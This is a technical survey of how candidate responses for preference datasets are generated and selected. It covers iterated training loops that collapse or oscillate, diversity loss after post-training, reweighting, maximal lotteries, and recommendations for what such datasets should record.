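| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain for the language model | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best and worst response, according to the judge | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Two responses that both seem likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Always the same small and large Qwen models | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The last row bears on whether reward models generalise from narrow data. Pairs from the same two Qwen models made the best training data for the language model, but the reward model improved barely a third as much with them as with random pairs from the whole pool. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. Some of the difference may instead come from the labels, because that method skips the judge and always treats the larger model's response as better. Still, a reward model trained only on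 pairs from two models may well learn to tell those models apart instead of learning what makes a response good.

Selecting response pairs deliberately doesn't always work better than choosing them at random. Oh and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on their own responses, with the same prompt pool, judge and labelling budget for each method. The selection method favoured prompts on which the model was most uncertain, and then pairs with a large predicted gap between the two responses. It gave no consistent improvement over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per round, though it did prevent occasional collapses in general ability in one small model, Gemma 2B. The study tested only one selection method, but there is reason to expect limited gains when all the responses come from one model, because selection can't add a kind of reply that the model never wrote.

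All four experiments measure quality on a single scale, so they don't show whose preferences a model learns. Selecting for a large gap in quality could make disagreements about values harder to see. A general judge would give similar scores to a thoughtful religious reply to a grieving person and a thoughtful secular one, so a rule that selects for large gaps would rarely pair them. Pairs of strong responses did poorly in tests by Melikidze and colleagues, but an annotator's choice between the religious and secular replies would reveal more about what grieving people want than a choice between either of them and a careless answer.

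## What happens when the trained model supplies the next candidates

Developers often collect preferences in rounds. They train a model on people's choices, use it to generate the next candidates, and train it again on people's choices among those, as Anthropic did for HH-RLHF. If one round makes religious replies rarer, annotators have fewer chances to choose them in the next.

### Three controls

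Chen and colleagues modelled this loop by repeating the IPO formula, in which responses with higher Borda scores gain probability. If p(y) is the current model's probability of giving response y, each round has three steps:

candidate mix: D(y) = λ × p(y) + (1 − λ) × fixed(y)

reference model: ref(y) ∝ p(y)^α × start(y)^(1 − α)

new model: new p(y) ∝ ref(y) × exp(k × B(y))

B(y) is the Borda score of y against candidates drawn from D. A share λ of the candidates comes from the current model, and the rest come from a fixed source, such as an older model. The strength of each update is k. Training is meant to keep the model near a reference model, and α sets how closely that reference follows the current model. When α is 0, every round starts from the original reference. When α is 1, each round builds on the one before, so the changes add up.

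### Collapse onto one response

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a secular reply to a religious one. A curt list of telephone numbers loses to the secular reply 95% of the time and to the religious one 90% of the time. These preferences are strongly transitive, so the mix of candidates can't change the ranking. The model starts by giving each of the three replies equally often. We set k to 5 and both λ and α to 1.

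In the first round, the Borda scores are 68.3% for the secular reply, 60% for the religious one and 21.7% for the list. The 8.3-point gap between the top two multiplies the odds of a secular reply against a religious one by exp(5 × 0.083), or 1.52. By the second round the list is rare. Because both other replies beat it easily, its decline widens the gap between them to 9.7 points, which multiplies the odds by a further 1.63.

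| After round | Secular | Religious | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 56.9% | 37.5% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 70.7% | 28.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 19.7% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0.7% | Almost none |

After ten rounds, the model hardly ever gives the reply that 40% of people prefer. A set of four draws would include that reply only 3% of the time, so new preference data would provide little evidence of whether people still wanted it.

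Chen and colleagues prove that this always happens when α is 1, provided that preferences are strongly transitive and each response does strictly better than the next in the ranking against at least one opponent. When α is below 1, the model keeps some variety. Once it settles, its probabilities satisfy:

p(y) ∝ start(y) × exp(k / (1 − α) × B(y))

Raising α from 0 to 0.9 therefore has the same long-run effect as making k ten times larger. In the example, the model settles at 58% secular and 36% religious replies when α is 0, at 73% and 27% when α is 0.5, and at 99.3% and 0.7% when α is 0.9.

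The source of the candidates matters much less here than the moving reference, which causes the collapse. Letting the model supply its own candidates only speeds it up. If every round used the same mix, in which each reply made up a third, and α stayed at 1, religious replies would still fall to 1.5% after ten rounds.

### Endless oscillation

Drawing candidates from the current model matters more when majority preferences form a cycle, as they did for Ana, Ben and Carla. If the model mostly gives secular replies, religious replies win most of their comparisons, and training makes them common. Practical replies then start to win, and after them secular replies win again.

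For three responses that each win one contest and lose another by the same margin, Chen and colleagues prove that the model never settles, unless it starts at exactly equal shares, if:

α² + m² × k² × λ² / 3 > 1

Here m is the majority's win rate minus ½. The proof covers the case where the original reference and the fixed mix both have equal shares and the model starts close to equal shares. Ana, Ben and Carla's two-to-one majorities make m equal to 1/6. The model then oscillates if k × λ is above 10.4 when α is 0, or above 4.5 when α is 0.9. If α is 1, any amount of sampling from the current model makes it oscillate.

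A second theorem guarantees that the model settles on the same probabilities from any starting point, for any preferences, if:

α + k × λ × N / 2 < 1

N measures how far the win rates as a whole are from 50%. It is the largest singular value of the table of win rates after subtracting ½ from every entry. In the three-person example, N is 0.29, so the guarantee holds for k × λ below 6.9 when α is 0, but only below 0.7 when α is 0.9. A model that fails this condition may still settle. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee variety, because the model can settle on probabilities that heavily favour one response.

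### Simulations with HelpSteer scores

To see how common these failures might be, Chen and colleagues built 7,497 HelpSteer tables of win rates and ran the loop for 3,000 rounds on the 118 that had cycles and the 4,924 that were strongly transitive. They left out the rest, which were neither. The cycles appeared because they compared each pair of responses on just one of five rated qualities, such as correctness or verbosity, picked at random.

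In the cyclic tables, the average size of the swings grew as α or k × λ increased, though it varied widely from table to table. In the strongly transitive tables, raising either brought the model's variety close to zero. Similar patterns appeared in test cases where the researchers estimated each win rate from only five simulated comparisons.

However, the main simulations varied k × λ only through k, keeping λ at ½. In separate runs that varied λ, a larger share of candidates from the current model slightly increased the variety that remained in the strongly transitive tables. The simulations therefore support the warnings about strong updates and a moving reference, but not the idea that sampling from the current model causes collapse by itself.

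They are also far from real training. Each table has four fixed responses and constructed preferences that never change, and the researchers didn't retrain a language model. A real model can write new kinds of response between rounds, and what it learns from one prompt can affect its responses to others.

### Loops with real language models

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) retrained language models in a loop. They first gave a small Qwen model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. In each later round of DPO, they used the latest model's responses as the chosen ones and the initial model's responses as the rejected ones. This imitates users who always prefer the newest model.

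When each round continued from the previous model, which also served as the reference, these traits often grew stronger and in some runs became extreme. When each round restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stopped growing. These setups correspond to α = 1 and α = 0, so the result fits the theory. But the model's choice of words became less predictable at first, and narrowed only in runs where the text became incoherent. A model can therefore become more uniform in attitude while varying its wording more. The experiment can't show whether human choices would stop the process, because the newest response always won, however extreme it was.

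In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on comparisons between its own responses, judged by a separate reward model. Training ran for four rounds of DPO, with 5,000 new prompts per round. GPT-4o identified the most prominent features of the responses, such as conciseness or vividness. Over the rounds, the mix of features moved away from its starting point, and average response length grew from 1,409 to 1,709 characters. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 13.1% over the same period, so a developer looking only at that score wouldn't have noticed the drift.

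### When the loop can keep both answers

A model trained repeatedly on people's choices among its own responses can keep producing replies that the minority prefers. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that learns to imitate the chosen responses instead of raising the scores of the most popular ones. One of two conflicting preferences decides the choice from each candidate set. If 60% of choices come from people who always want a secular reply and 40% from people who always want a religious one, the model settles at close to 60% secular and 40% religious replies, as long as the candidate sets are very large.

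Replies preferred by a minority are more likely to disappear when candidate sets are small. Suppose religious replies have become rare. A set of four candidates is about four times as likely as a single draw to include one, and 40% of annotators choose it when it appears. The share of religious replies then grows by a factor of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 per round. With pairs, the factor is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so religious replies die out. Under these assumptions, a minority's favourite survives only if the minority's share of annotators is larger than one divided by the number of candidates in a set, which for pairs would require more than half of the annotators.

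The researchers' tests show that the balance can be fragile. They retrained an image generator on its own pictures, using preferences for different classes of object, and measured variety by the entropy of the classes. Entropy was 0.03 with a single preference and 1.10 with two equally common ones. When one preference guided only 30% of the choices, entropy was 0.04, so the other determined almost all the output. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) had earlier proved a more general limit in *The Alignment Game*, for loops in which a company and then the public select a model's outputs by the Bradley–Terry formula. No such loop can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both sides equal influence and make the outcome independent of the starting point.

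### Does preference training narrow what models write?

A loop can restrict later candidates in this way only if training makes a model's responses less varied. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, tested this with reviews of 742 books. They compared ten human reviews of each book with up to ten from each model, and used a classifier to score how positive each review was. The table shows how many books had an average positivity score above 0.95 out of 1.

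| Source of the reviews | Books with very positive reviews on average |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 before further training | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 after supervised fine-tuning) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat (after RLHF) | 82.1% |

Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as particular people lowered its figure only from 82.1% to 58.1%. Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat learned from different data, so the gap between them isn't due to RLHF alone. These models also date from 2023.

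In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a newer model with public versions from every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from versions of the model on 15 tasks and measured variety by how far apart the answers' embeddings were. The "Think" line is trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning, and the "Instruct" line on a broader mix of direct answers. The table gives changes as a percentage of the original model's variety.

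| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

Most of the variety was lost before any preference training, when the models learned to copy example answers. DPO removed more variety where more was left. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a Llama model that summarised news articles. After supervised training on a different kind of text, the model's summaries had a diversity score of 0.46, and five preference-training methods lowered it to between 0.21 and 0.41. When the supervised training had used news articles, the score was already 0.30, and preference training left it at 0.30 or 0.31. Preference training can thus narrow a model's answers, but how much depends on the training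 before it.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer views

Some of this narrowing is what people want. Wu and colleagues also collected solutions to 100 programming problems and found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were more than twice as accurate as the average human programmer. The models' correct solutions used a narrower range of algorithms, but that matters less to someone who needs one working program. Book reviews, in contrast, are less useful to a reader deciding whether to buy a book if they are all glowing.

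Karouzos and colleagues separated the two kinds of loss by measuring variety again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from the models giving fewer wrong answers. In mathematics 57–64% of the loss remained, as did 83% on a test of following formatting instructions, where the models had stopped giving many answers that were also correct.

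Questions of value have no correct answers to filter by. On prompts from PRISM, the Think model's answers lost 78% of their variety, yet an AI judge preferred them to the original model's more than 80% of the time. The Think model's answers still often contradicted one another, which could reflect different points of view or inconsistency. Karouzos and colleagues note that they can't tell from their measures which perspectives disappeared.

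*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO greatly over-represent the majority view when people want different responses. In DPO, for example, a 60% majority for the secular reply implies a score gap of 0.41 between the two replies. With DPO's β constant set to 0.1, a model that first gave both replies equally often would end up giving the secular one 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of that, but even a single round pushes the model in that direction.

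Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, observed this kind of amplification in trained models. They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often gave different answers, and varied each group's share of the training examples from 0% to 100%. After supervised fine-tuning, alone or followed by DPO, GRPO or both, the models favoured the more common side by more than its share of the examples. Asking the models to reason before answering brought them much closer to the proportions in the training examples. The test used multiple-choice answers to reworded versions of the training questions, so the effect on ordinary conversation could be smaller. On questions that training hadn't covered, the models' opinions shifted in the same direction, but less.

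Further training didn't always undo a model's existing lean toward one group. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced examples restored equal treatment, but DPO on balanced examples left the Llama model almost unchanged. DPO needed a clear majority of examples from the neglected group to rebalance a strongly one-sided model. If religious replies have become rare after several rounds, a balanced set of new comparisons may therefore not be enough to bring them back.

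## Ways of choosing candidates, and what each leaves undecided

If religious replies have become rare after several rounds of training, developers must put them back among the candidates before annotators can choose them. They can ask a model for more varied replies or ask people to write some. Other remedies keep the same candidates and change how much each comparison counts, how training combines the comparisons, or what answers annotators can give. Coverage, weighting and context each need a different remedy.

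### Asking a model for variety

The Community Alignment dataset applies this idea, mostly in conversations of two to four turns. Llama 3.3 70B wrote every candidate. On the first turn, it generated three candidates together in one output, and the fourth was a default reply. On later turns, it generated all four together. The instruction resembled the one in the training experiment, but also required each response to make sense on its own and ruled out openings such as "As a X".

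This mainly improves coverage. It also reduces near-duplicates in a set, which lowers the risk of split votes and accidental decoys. It changes the weighting too, although nobody has decided what the weighting should be.

For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same candidates, so researchers can see whether people disagree about identical replies. HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt. Even with ten annotators, a five-to-five split between two replies means the true level of support for either could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, so estimates of how many people hold a view have to pool similar prompts.

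Verbalized sampling is another way to get several replies from one output. In the version described in *Gacha Decoding* (2026), the model writes several responses, estimates the probability of each, and tries to sample them at random from everything it might have said. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), annotators tend to prefer familiar text, so preference training concentrates a model on its most typical answer, and asking for a whole distribution brings out less likely ones. If that explanation is right, widening the set of candidates won't remove the annotators' preference for familiar text, so an unusual reply may still lose the comparison.

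Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling probably comes from writing the answers together, and the probabilities may add little to the variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for many answers, using simple questions that have many possible answers. With up to 100 answers, a small Llama model covered 93.8% of the possibilities with verbalized sampling and 92.4% without it, while GPT-4o covered 87.2% with it and 92.8% without it. With up to ten answers, which is closer to the size of a candidate set, the two prompts differed by less than two percentage points for either model.

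*Gacha Decoding* describes another method, in which the model first samples a short plan at a high temperature and then writes the reply at the usual temperature, so the replies vary in purpose. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of a model's layers to their state before post-training. This produced more varied answers to open-ended questions in three model families, while most answers stayed correct, and it also worked with verbalized sampling. Restoring layers requires no instruction about values, but it gives the pretraining text more influence over which replies are common.

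### Who decides what counts as variety

Whoever writes the instruction for diverse candidates has power over which replies annotators can choose from. In Community Alignment, much of that selection depended on how Llama interpreted "diverse values" for each prompt. Llama also drafted the prompts that many annotators shared, under an instruction to avoid politics, human rights, physical health, and mental or emotional health, which would probably have excluded the grief prompt. Annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts, and their instructions suggested religion, family and politics as topics, but those prompts don't have ten people judging the same replies.

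The best answer to this objection is that ordinary sampling also favors some responses over others, but by criteria nobody wrote down. If an instruction is published, critics can reword it and count how the candidates change. A developer could also use several instructions written by different people and check whether the conclusions depend on which one produced the candidates. These checks measure the effects of the choice of instruction, though the choice still isn't neutral.

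A second objection is that values nobody thought of may stay missing. Even with joint generation, 40% of the sets for everyday prompts had no traditional reply, although the researchers were checking for that value. Zhang and colleagues answer that the joint sets often contain values outside the two dimensions they measured, such as a reply to a procrastinator that defended slowing down. Reading such examples can reveal unexpected variety but can't show which values are absent, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their preliminary study could have missed important dimensions.

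Staged contrasts may also make people look more divided than they are. In the survey, Americans chose the ordinary reply 61% of the time. If that reply had been missing and the three curated replies were equally popular, each would have received a third of the choices, assuming IIA. The population would have seemed split three ways, even though most people preferred the same ordinary reply. The first turns of Community Alignment include a default reply, which helps prevent this, but the later turns don't.

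Exaggeration is a particular risk when a model writes on behalf of a group. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can react strongly to a group label while overstating differences that surveys of the group don't support, and that nearly identical answers are appropriate where people really do agree. Staged contrasts can be defended on the grounds that a candidate set can measure a population's preferences without resembling the population. Annotators can reject a caricature, and their choices will then show that it was unpopular. But this works only if the set also contains a moderate version of the same view. An annotator who wants a gently religious reply and sees only a sermon may choose the secular reply, and that choice will be counted as a preference against religious comfort.

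Developers could combine the two methods by randomly giving some annotators candidates written together as a set and others candidates sampled in the ordinary way, using the same prompts for both groups. The first group would show what people choose when they have real alternatives, and the second would show how often the usual candidates already satisfy them.

### Candidates that people write

People can supply replies that no model would have produced. Volunteers wrote the conversations in OpenAssistant as well as judging them, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset takes its candidates from Reddit. These sources have their own selection biases, since only people who use a forum and choose to answer can add a candidate.

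Zhang and colleagues tried a more direct method in their preliminary study, inviting participants to describe another reply if none of the prepared ones suited them. This showed that people can point out gaps in a candidate set. But the researchers used Llama to write the replies for the main survey, so they didn't test whether human-written candidates lead to a different trained model.

Candidates written by annotators might improve coverage. Suppose 16% of annotators would write a religious reply to the grief prompt. If ten of them each write one reply, there is an 83% chance that at least one is religious. If a model gives a religious reply 4% of the time, four independent draws include one only 15% of the time. A second group of annotators would then have to compare the replies, because a writer's preference for their own text does not indicate how many people share it.

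Human-written candidates can also make a reply's content vary with who wrote it. If people write the religious replies and a model writes the secular ones, a reward model may learn to recognise human prose instead of religious comfort. Having annotators edit a model's reply would reduce the difference in prose, and their changes would show what they thought was missing. But annotators who start from the model's answer may adjust its tone and keep its overall approach.

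An AI assistant can write candidate responses on each person's behalf. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public platform on which personal AI agents take part in group discussions for their users. An agent that thinks an important position is missing can add a statement for the others to rank. Preference datasets lack this kind of open agenda. The study also used embedding similarity to compare the opinions that agents submitted for different users in the same discussion.

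| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From stored notes about the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| From stored notes, by agents hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Agents hosted elsewhere probably ran on a wider range of models, yet their opinions were just as alike. Longer notes about a user didn't make the opinions more distinctive either, and in one discussion 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. An open agenda adds little if everyone's agent proposes much the same thing. Asking the person about the topic did seem to make the opinions more distinctive, but the evidence is only 33 opinions, and people who agree to an interview may differ from other users.

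### Reweighting the comparisons

Developers who know how often each pair occurred can make the data count as if a different mix had produced them. They first choose a target, which is the probability that each pair should have had. They then multiply the penalty for each comparison between y and z by a weight:

weight(y, z) = target probability of the pair / actual probability of the pair

If the two responses are drawn independently, the pair's actual probability is proportional to D(y) × D(z). The same product multiplies each pair's penalty in the loss that Halpern and colleagues analyse. The weight replaces this product with the target probability. With unlimited data, training would then give the same scores as training on the target mix.

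Real datasets are limited in size, so rare pairs make the result noisy. For example, the target might be equal shares for the model that gives a secular reply 80% of the time, a practical one 15% and a religious one 5%. The table shows what 10,000 random pairs from this model would contain, and its last column gives the standard error of a win rate near 50%. The other 6,650 pairs contain two replies of the same kind.

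| Pair | Number of comparisons | Weight | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular and practical | 2,400 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| Secular and religious | 800 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Practical and religious | 150 | 14.8 | 4.1 |

After weighting, the 150 comparisons in the last row count as much as the 2,400 in the first. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 3,350 comparisons between different kinds of reply then give only about as much precision as 1,080 equally weighted ones. If preferences matched those of the 20 annotators in the clone example, the secular reply would lead by 1.7 points when all three kinds are equally common, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. The religious reply would therefore wrongly come out ahead about one time in six.

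If religious replies made up 1% of the draws and secular ones 84%, there would be only 30 comparisons between practical and religious replies, each with a weight of 74. If the model never wrote a religious reply, there would be no records to reweight. Reweighting can therefore change how much each comparison counts, but it can't supply comparisons that were never collected. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) makes the related point that learning is more efficient when win rates are far from even and the comparisons connect the responses well. Giving a few records a large weight doesn't create the missing connections, and reweighting can't undo a context effect either.

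In verbalized sampling, the model outputs a probability with each response, but the actual probabilities may still be unknown. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a gap between the distributions models describe and the responses they produce. In one example, a model gave the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target distribution. Sampling the model many times and counting the responses is a safer way to estimate the actual probabilities.

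The hardest decision is which target to use, because the target can determine which reply ranks first, as the share of practical replies did in the clone example. A developer could give every kind of reply an equal share, match the shares that people choose in a survey, or weight replies by their uniqueness. Equal shares require a list of kinds, and splitting "practical" into "counselling" and "paperwork" would change the result. Stating the target at least lets others see it and try a different one.

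### McFadden's correction

Economists have a well-known correction for sampled options, which looks as if it might avoid the need for a target. In 1978 Daniel McFadden studied how households choose where to live. A household may have thousands of possible homes, too many to include in the calculation. He showed that a researcher can keep the home the household chose, add a small sample of the others, and still estimate the right scores. If S is the reduced set and q(S given i) is the probability of creating it when the household chose i, the formula is:

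P(i chosen from S) = exp(score(i) + log q(S given i)) / Σ exp(score(j) + log q(S given j))

The sum covers the homes in S. Suppose three homes are equally popular, and the researcher keeps the chosen one and adds one other. If a household chose A, the researcher adds B 80% of the time. If it chose B, the researcher adds A 50% of the time. Among the sets that contain only A and B, A is then the chosen home 62% of the time. The correction adds log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, to A's side, which accounts for the whole difference.

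In this example, the household saw every home and the researcher made the sample afterwards. In a preference dataset, the sampler produces the candidates before the annotator chooses among them. The chance of producing a given set then doesn't depend on the choice, so q is the same for every option and cancels out. If IIA holds, the standard method gives the right scores without the correction. The correction would be useful if a developer dropped candidates after seeing the annotators' choices.

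If IIA fails, as it can with near-duplicates or context effects, so does the proof. The correction therefore works where the mix of candidates does the least harm. It also requires that the same reduced set could have been drawn whichever of its options had been chosen, and it can't estimate a score for a kind of home that never appears in any set.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Combining comparisons with a maximal lottery can remove the effect of the weighting without using a target. For any two responses, let the margin be the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A maximal lottery gives each response with some probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities has a positive average margin against it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always gives that response. In the cycle between Ana, Ben and Carla, it gives each response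 a third of the time.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a language model. Training looks for the model whose responses do best against its strongest possible opponent, usually by having the model compete with versions of itself. The result depends on win rates, not on how often each pair occurred, as long as the data are good enough to estimate every win rate. But a penalty keeps the model near its starting point, so responses that were rare at the start may stay rare.

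Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, compared ordinary RLHF with a form of Nash learning, using simulated people who ranked colours. Two people ranked red first, green second and blue last. Three ranked blue first, red second and green last. The researchers drew 2,048 comparisons from this population and trained copies of a small Gemma model with each method. They repeated the experiment without green, and again with preferences that formed a cycle.

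| Colours and preferences | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | Blue | Blue |
| Red, blue and green | Red | Blue |
| Three colours in a cycle | Green | Each about a third of the time |

Adding green switched RLHF's choice from blue to red because, with all three colors included, red wins seven individual contests, blue six and green two. The lottery stays with blue, which beats red three to two with or without green. The experiment confirms the theory in a real language model, but the answers were single words and every pair was equally common. It doesn't test whether Nash learning can estimate win rates between long replies that annotators rarely compared.

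Adding an option can still change the lottery's result. In the example with 23 voters, C always wins when A and C are the only options. Adding B creates a cycle, and B then wins 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. Whoever decides whether to include B therefore still has a great deal of power. The change may be reasonable, because B beats C, but it means that lotteries solve the weighting problem without solving the coverage problem.

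An exact copy of a response leaves the lottery's result unchanged, but Halpern and colleagues note that an approximate copy can change it, however close it is to the original. Suppose 50.5% of people prefer a secular reply to a religious one, so the lottery always gives the secular reply. A developer then adds a rewording of the secular reply that beats the original by 51% to 49% but loses to the religious reply by 50.5% to 49.5%. These preferences form a cycle, and the lottery now gives the religious reply half the time. Small errors in estimated win rates could have the same effect.

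Majority rule also has a drawback. Whether 60% or 99% of people always prefer the secular reply, the lottery never gives the religious one. Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning minimizes worst-case distortion, but that doesn't mean it preserves variety. If the trained model supplies the next candidates, the minority's reply will be missing from them.

### Letting annotators say more

Annotators could also give more information about the same candidates. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-three choices reveal more than pairwise choices about which tastes go together, such as whether people who like one religious reply also like another. The proof assumes that tastes follow a normal distribution.

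One simulation used a person's ranking of four options to predict which of two others that person would prefer. A model trained on pairs was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and one trained on choices among three was right 79% of the time. The benefit was much smaller with real ratings of jokes, films and sushi, at most about two percentage points over a standard model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives. Average popularity explained most of people's choices in those datasets.

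Knowing which tastes go together can still help in picking candidates. When researchers looked for the best two-item sushi menu, the standard model selected fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which had the broadest appeal. The model trained on choices among three replaced fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides people sharply, and more people found their favourite on the menu. Similarly, two popular secular replies may serve fewer people than one secular and one religious reply.

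Best-of-three choices give better information about weighting and near-duplicates, but they reintroduce context effects. If a poor secular reply makes a better secular one more attractive, analysts may mistake this for a connection between tastes. Having some of the same annotators also compare the replies in separate pairs would help distinguish the two.

Several comparisons from each person can reveal how firmly people are divided. Suppose annotators choose religious replies half the time. They might all be indifferent, or half might always choose the religious reply and half never. One choice per person gives the same result in both cases. If each person judges two prompts, indifferent people will choose two religious replies 25% of the time, two secular replies 25% of the time and one of each 50% of the time. In the divided population, nobody will choose one of each. Halpern and colleagues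 describe proofs that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of annotator under fairly mild conditions. Community Alignment has a median of 67 comparisons per annotator, so researchers could apply such methods to it.

The time an annotator takes to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences lead to quick decisions. They prove that choices and response times together can identify the population's average preference, even with one choice per person. They tested the method on simulated data and on choices between payments at different dates. It is harder to apply to chatbot replies, because annotators spend much of the time reading,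 and longer replies take longer to read whatever the annotator thinks of them.

A "none of these" option addresses coverage most directly. Suppose 100 annotators see four secular replies to the grief prompt, and 20 of them want a religious one. Without the option, all 100 choose a secular reply. With it, 80 might choose a secular reply and 20 might choose "none", which would indicate that something is missing. Developers could use a high rate of "none" on prompts about grief to decide where to look for new candidates.

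The "none" option doesn't show what those 20 people wanted. Some may have disliked the tone, and others may have chosen "none" to avoid a hard choice. A one-sentence explanation would help, and annotators gave one for 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment. The option also gives scores a fixed point. If people choose a reply three times as often as "none", its Bradley–Terry score is 1.1 above "none", whereas ordinary scores show only which reply is better. Using "none" as a fixed point assumes that everyone has a similar standard for rejecting the whole set.

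### What a dataset should record

Other researchers can check a dataset's candidates only if its builders keep the right information. The table lists what they would need.

| Information | What it lets others check |
|---|---|
| Models and versions, full instructions, temperature, and which responses share one output | Whether a different method gives different candidates |
| All generated responses and the rules for filtering them | Whether filtering removed a kind of reply |
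| Extra draws for a sample of prompts | How common each kind of reply was before anyone chose |
| The whole set shown, in its order on the screen | Effects of position and context |
| Each raw judgment, with an anonymous annotator number, time taken, ties and "none" | Whether people disagree consistently |
| How the builders recruited annotators, and whom they are meant to represent | Whose preferences the data describe |

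The extra draws add little work because nobody has to judge them. If 50 independent draws contain no religious reply, the model's rate for that prompt is probably below 6%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 draws without one. Pooling prompts gives a more precise average but can hide a prompt on which religious replies never occur.

Raw judgments matter because cleaning can remove disagreement that later researchers want to study, as it does in HelpSteer3-Preference. Who the annotators are matters for the same reason. Community Alignment required all annotators to know some English, even those who judged replies in Hindi or Portuguese, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the results may not represent places where people don't speak English.

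Builders would need to plan two additions before collection starts. They could run the direct test for context effects, with and without a third reply, on a random subset of prompts. They could also ask people outside the project to label the kinds of reply in a sample of candidate sets. A researcher who looks only for religious and secular replies won't notice, for example, that every candidate advises the user to talk to somebody and none suggests spending time alone.
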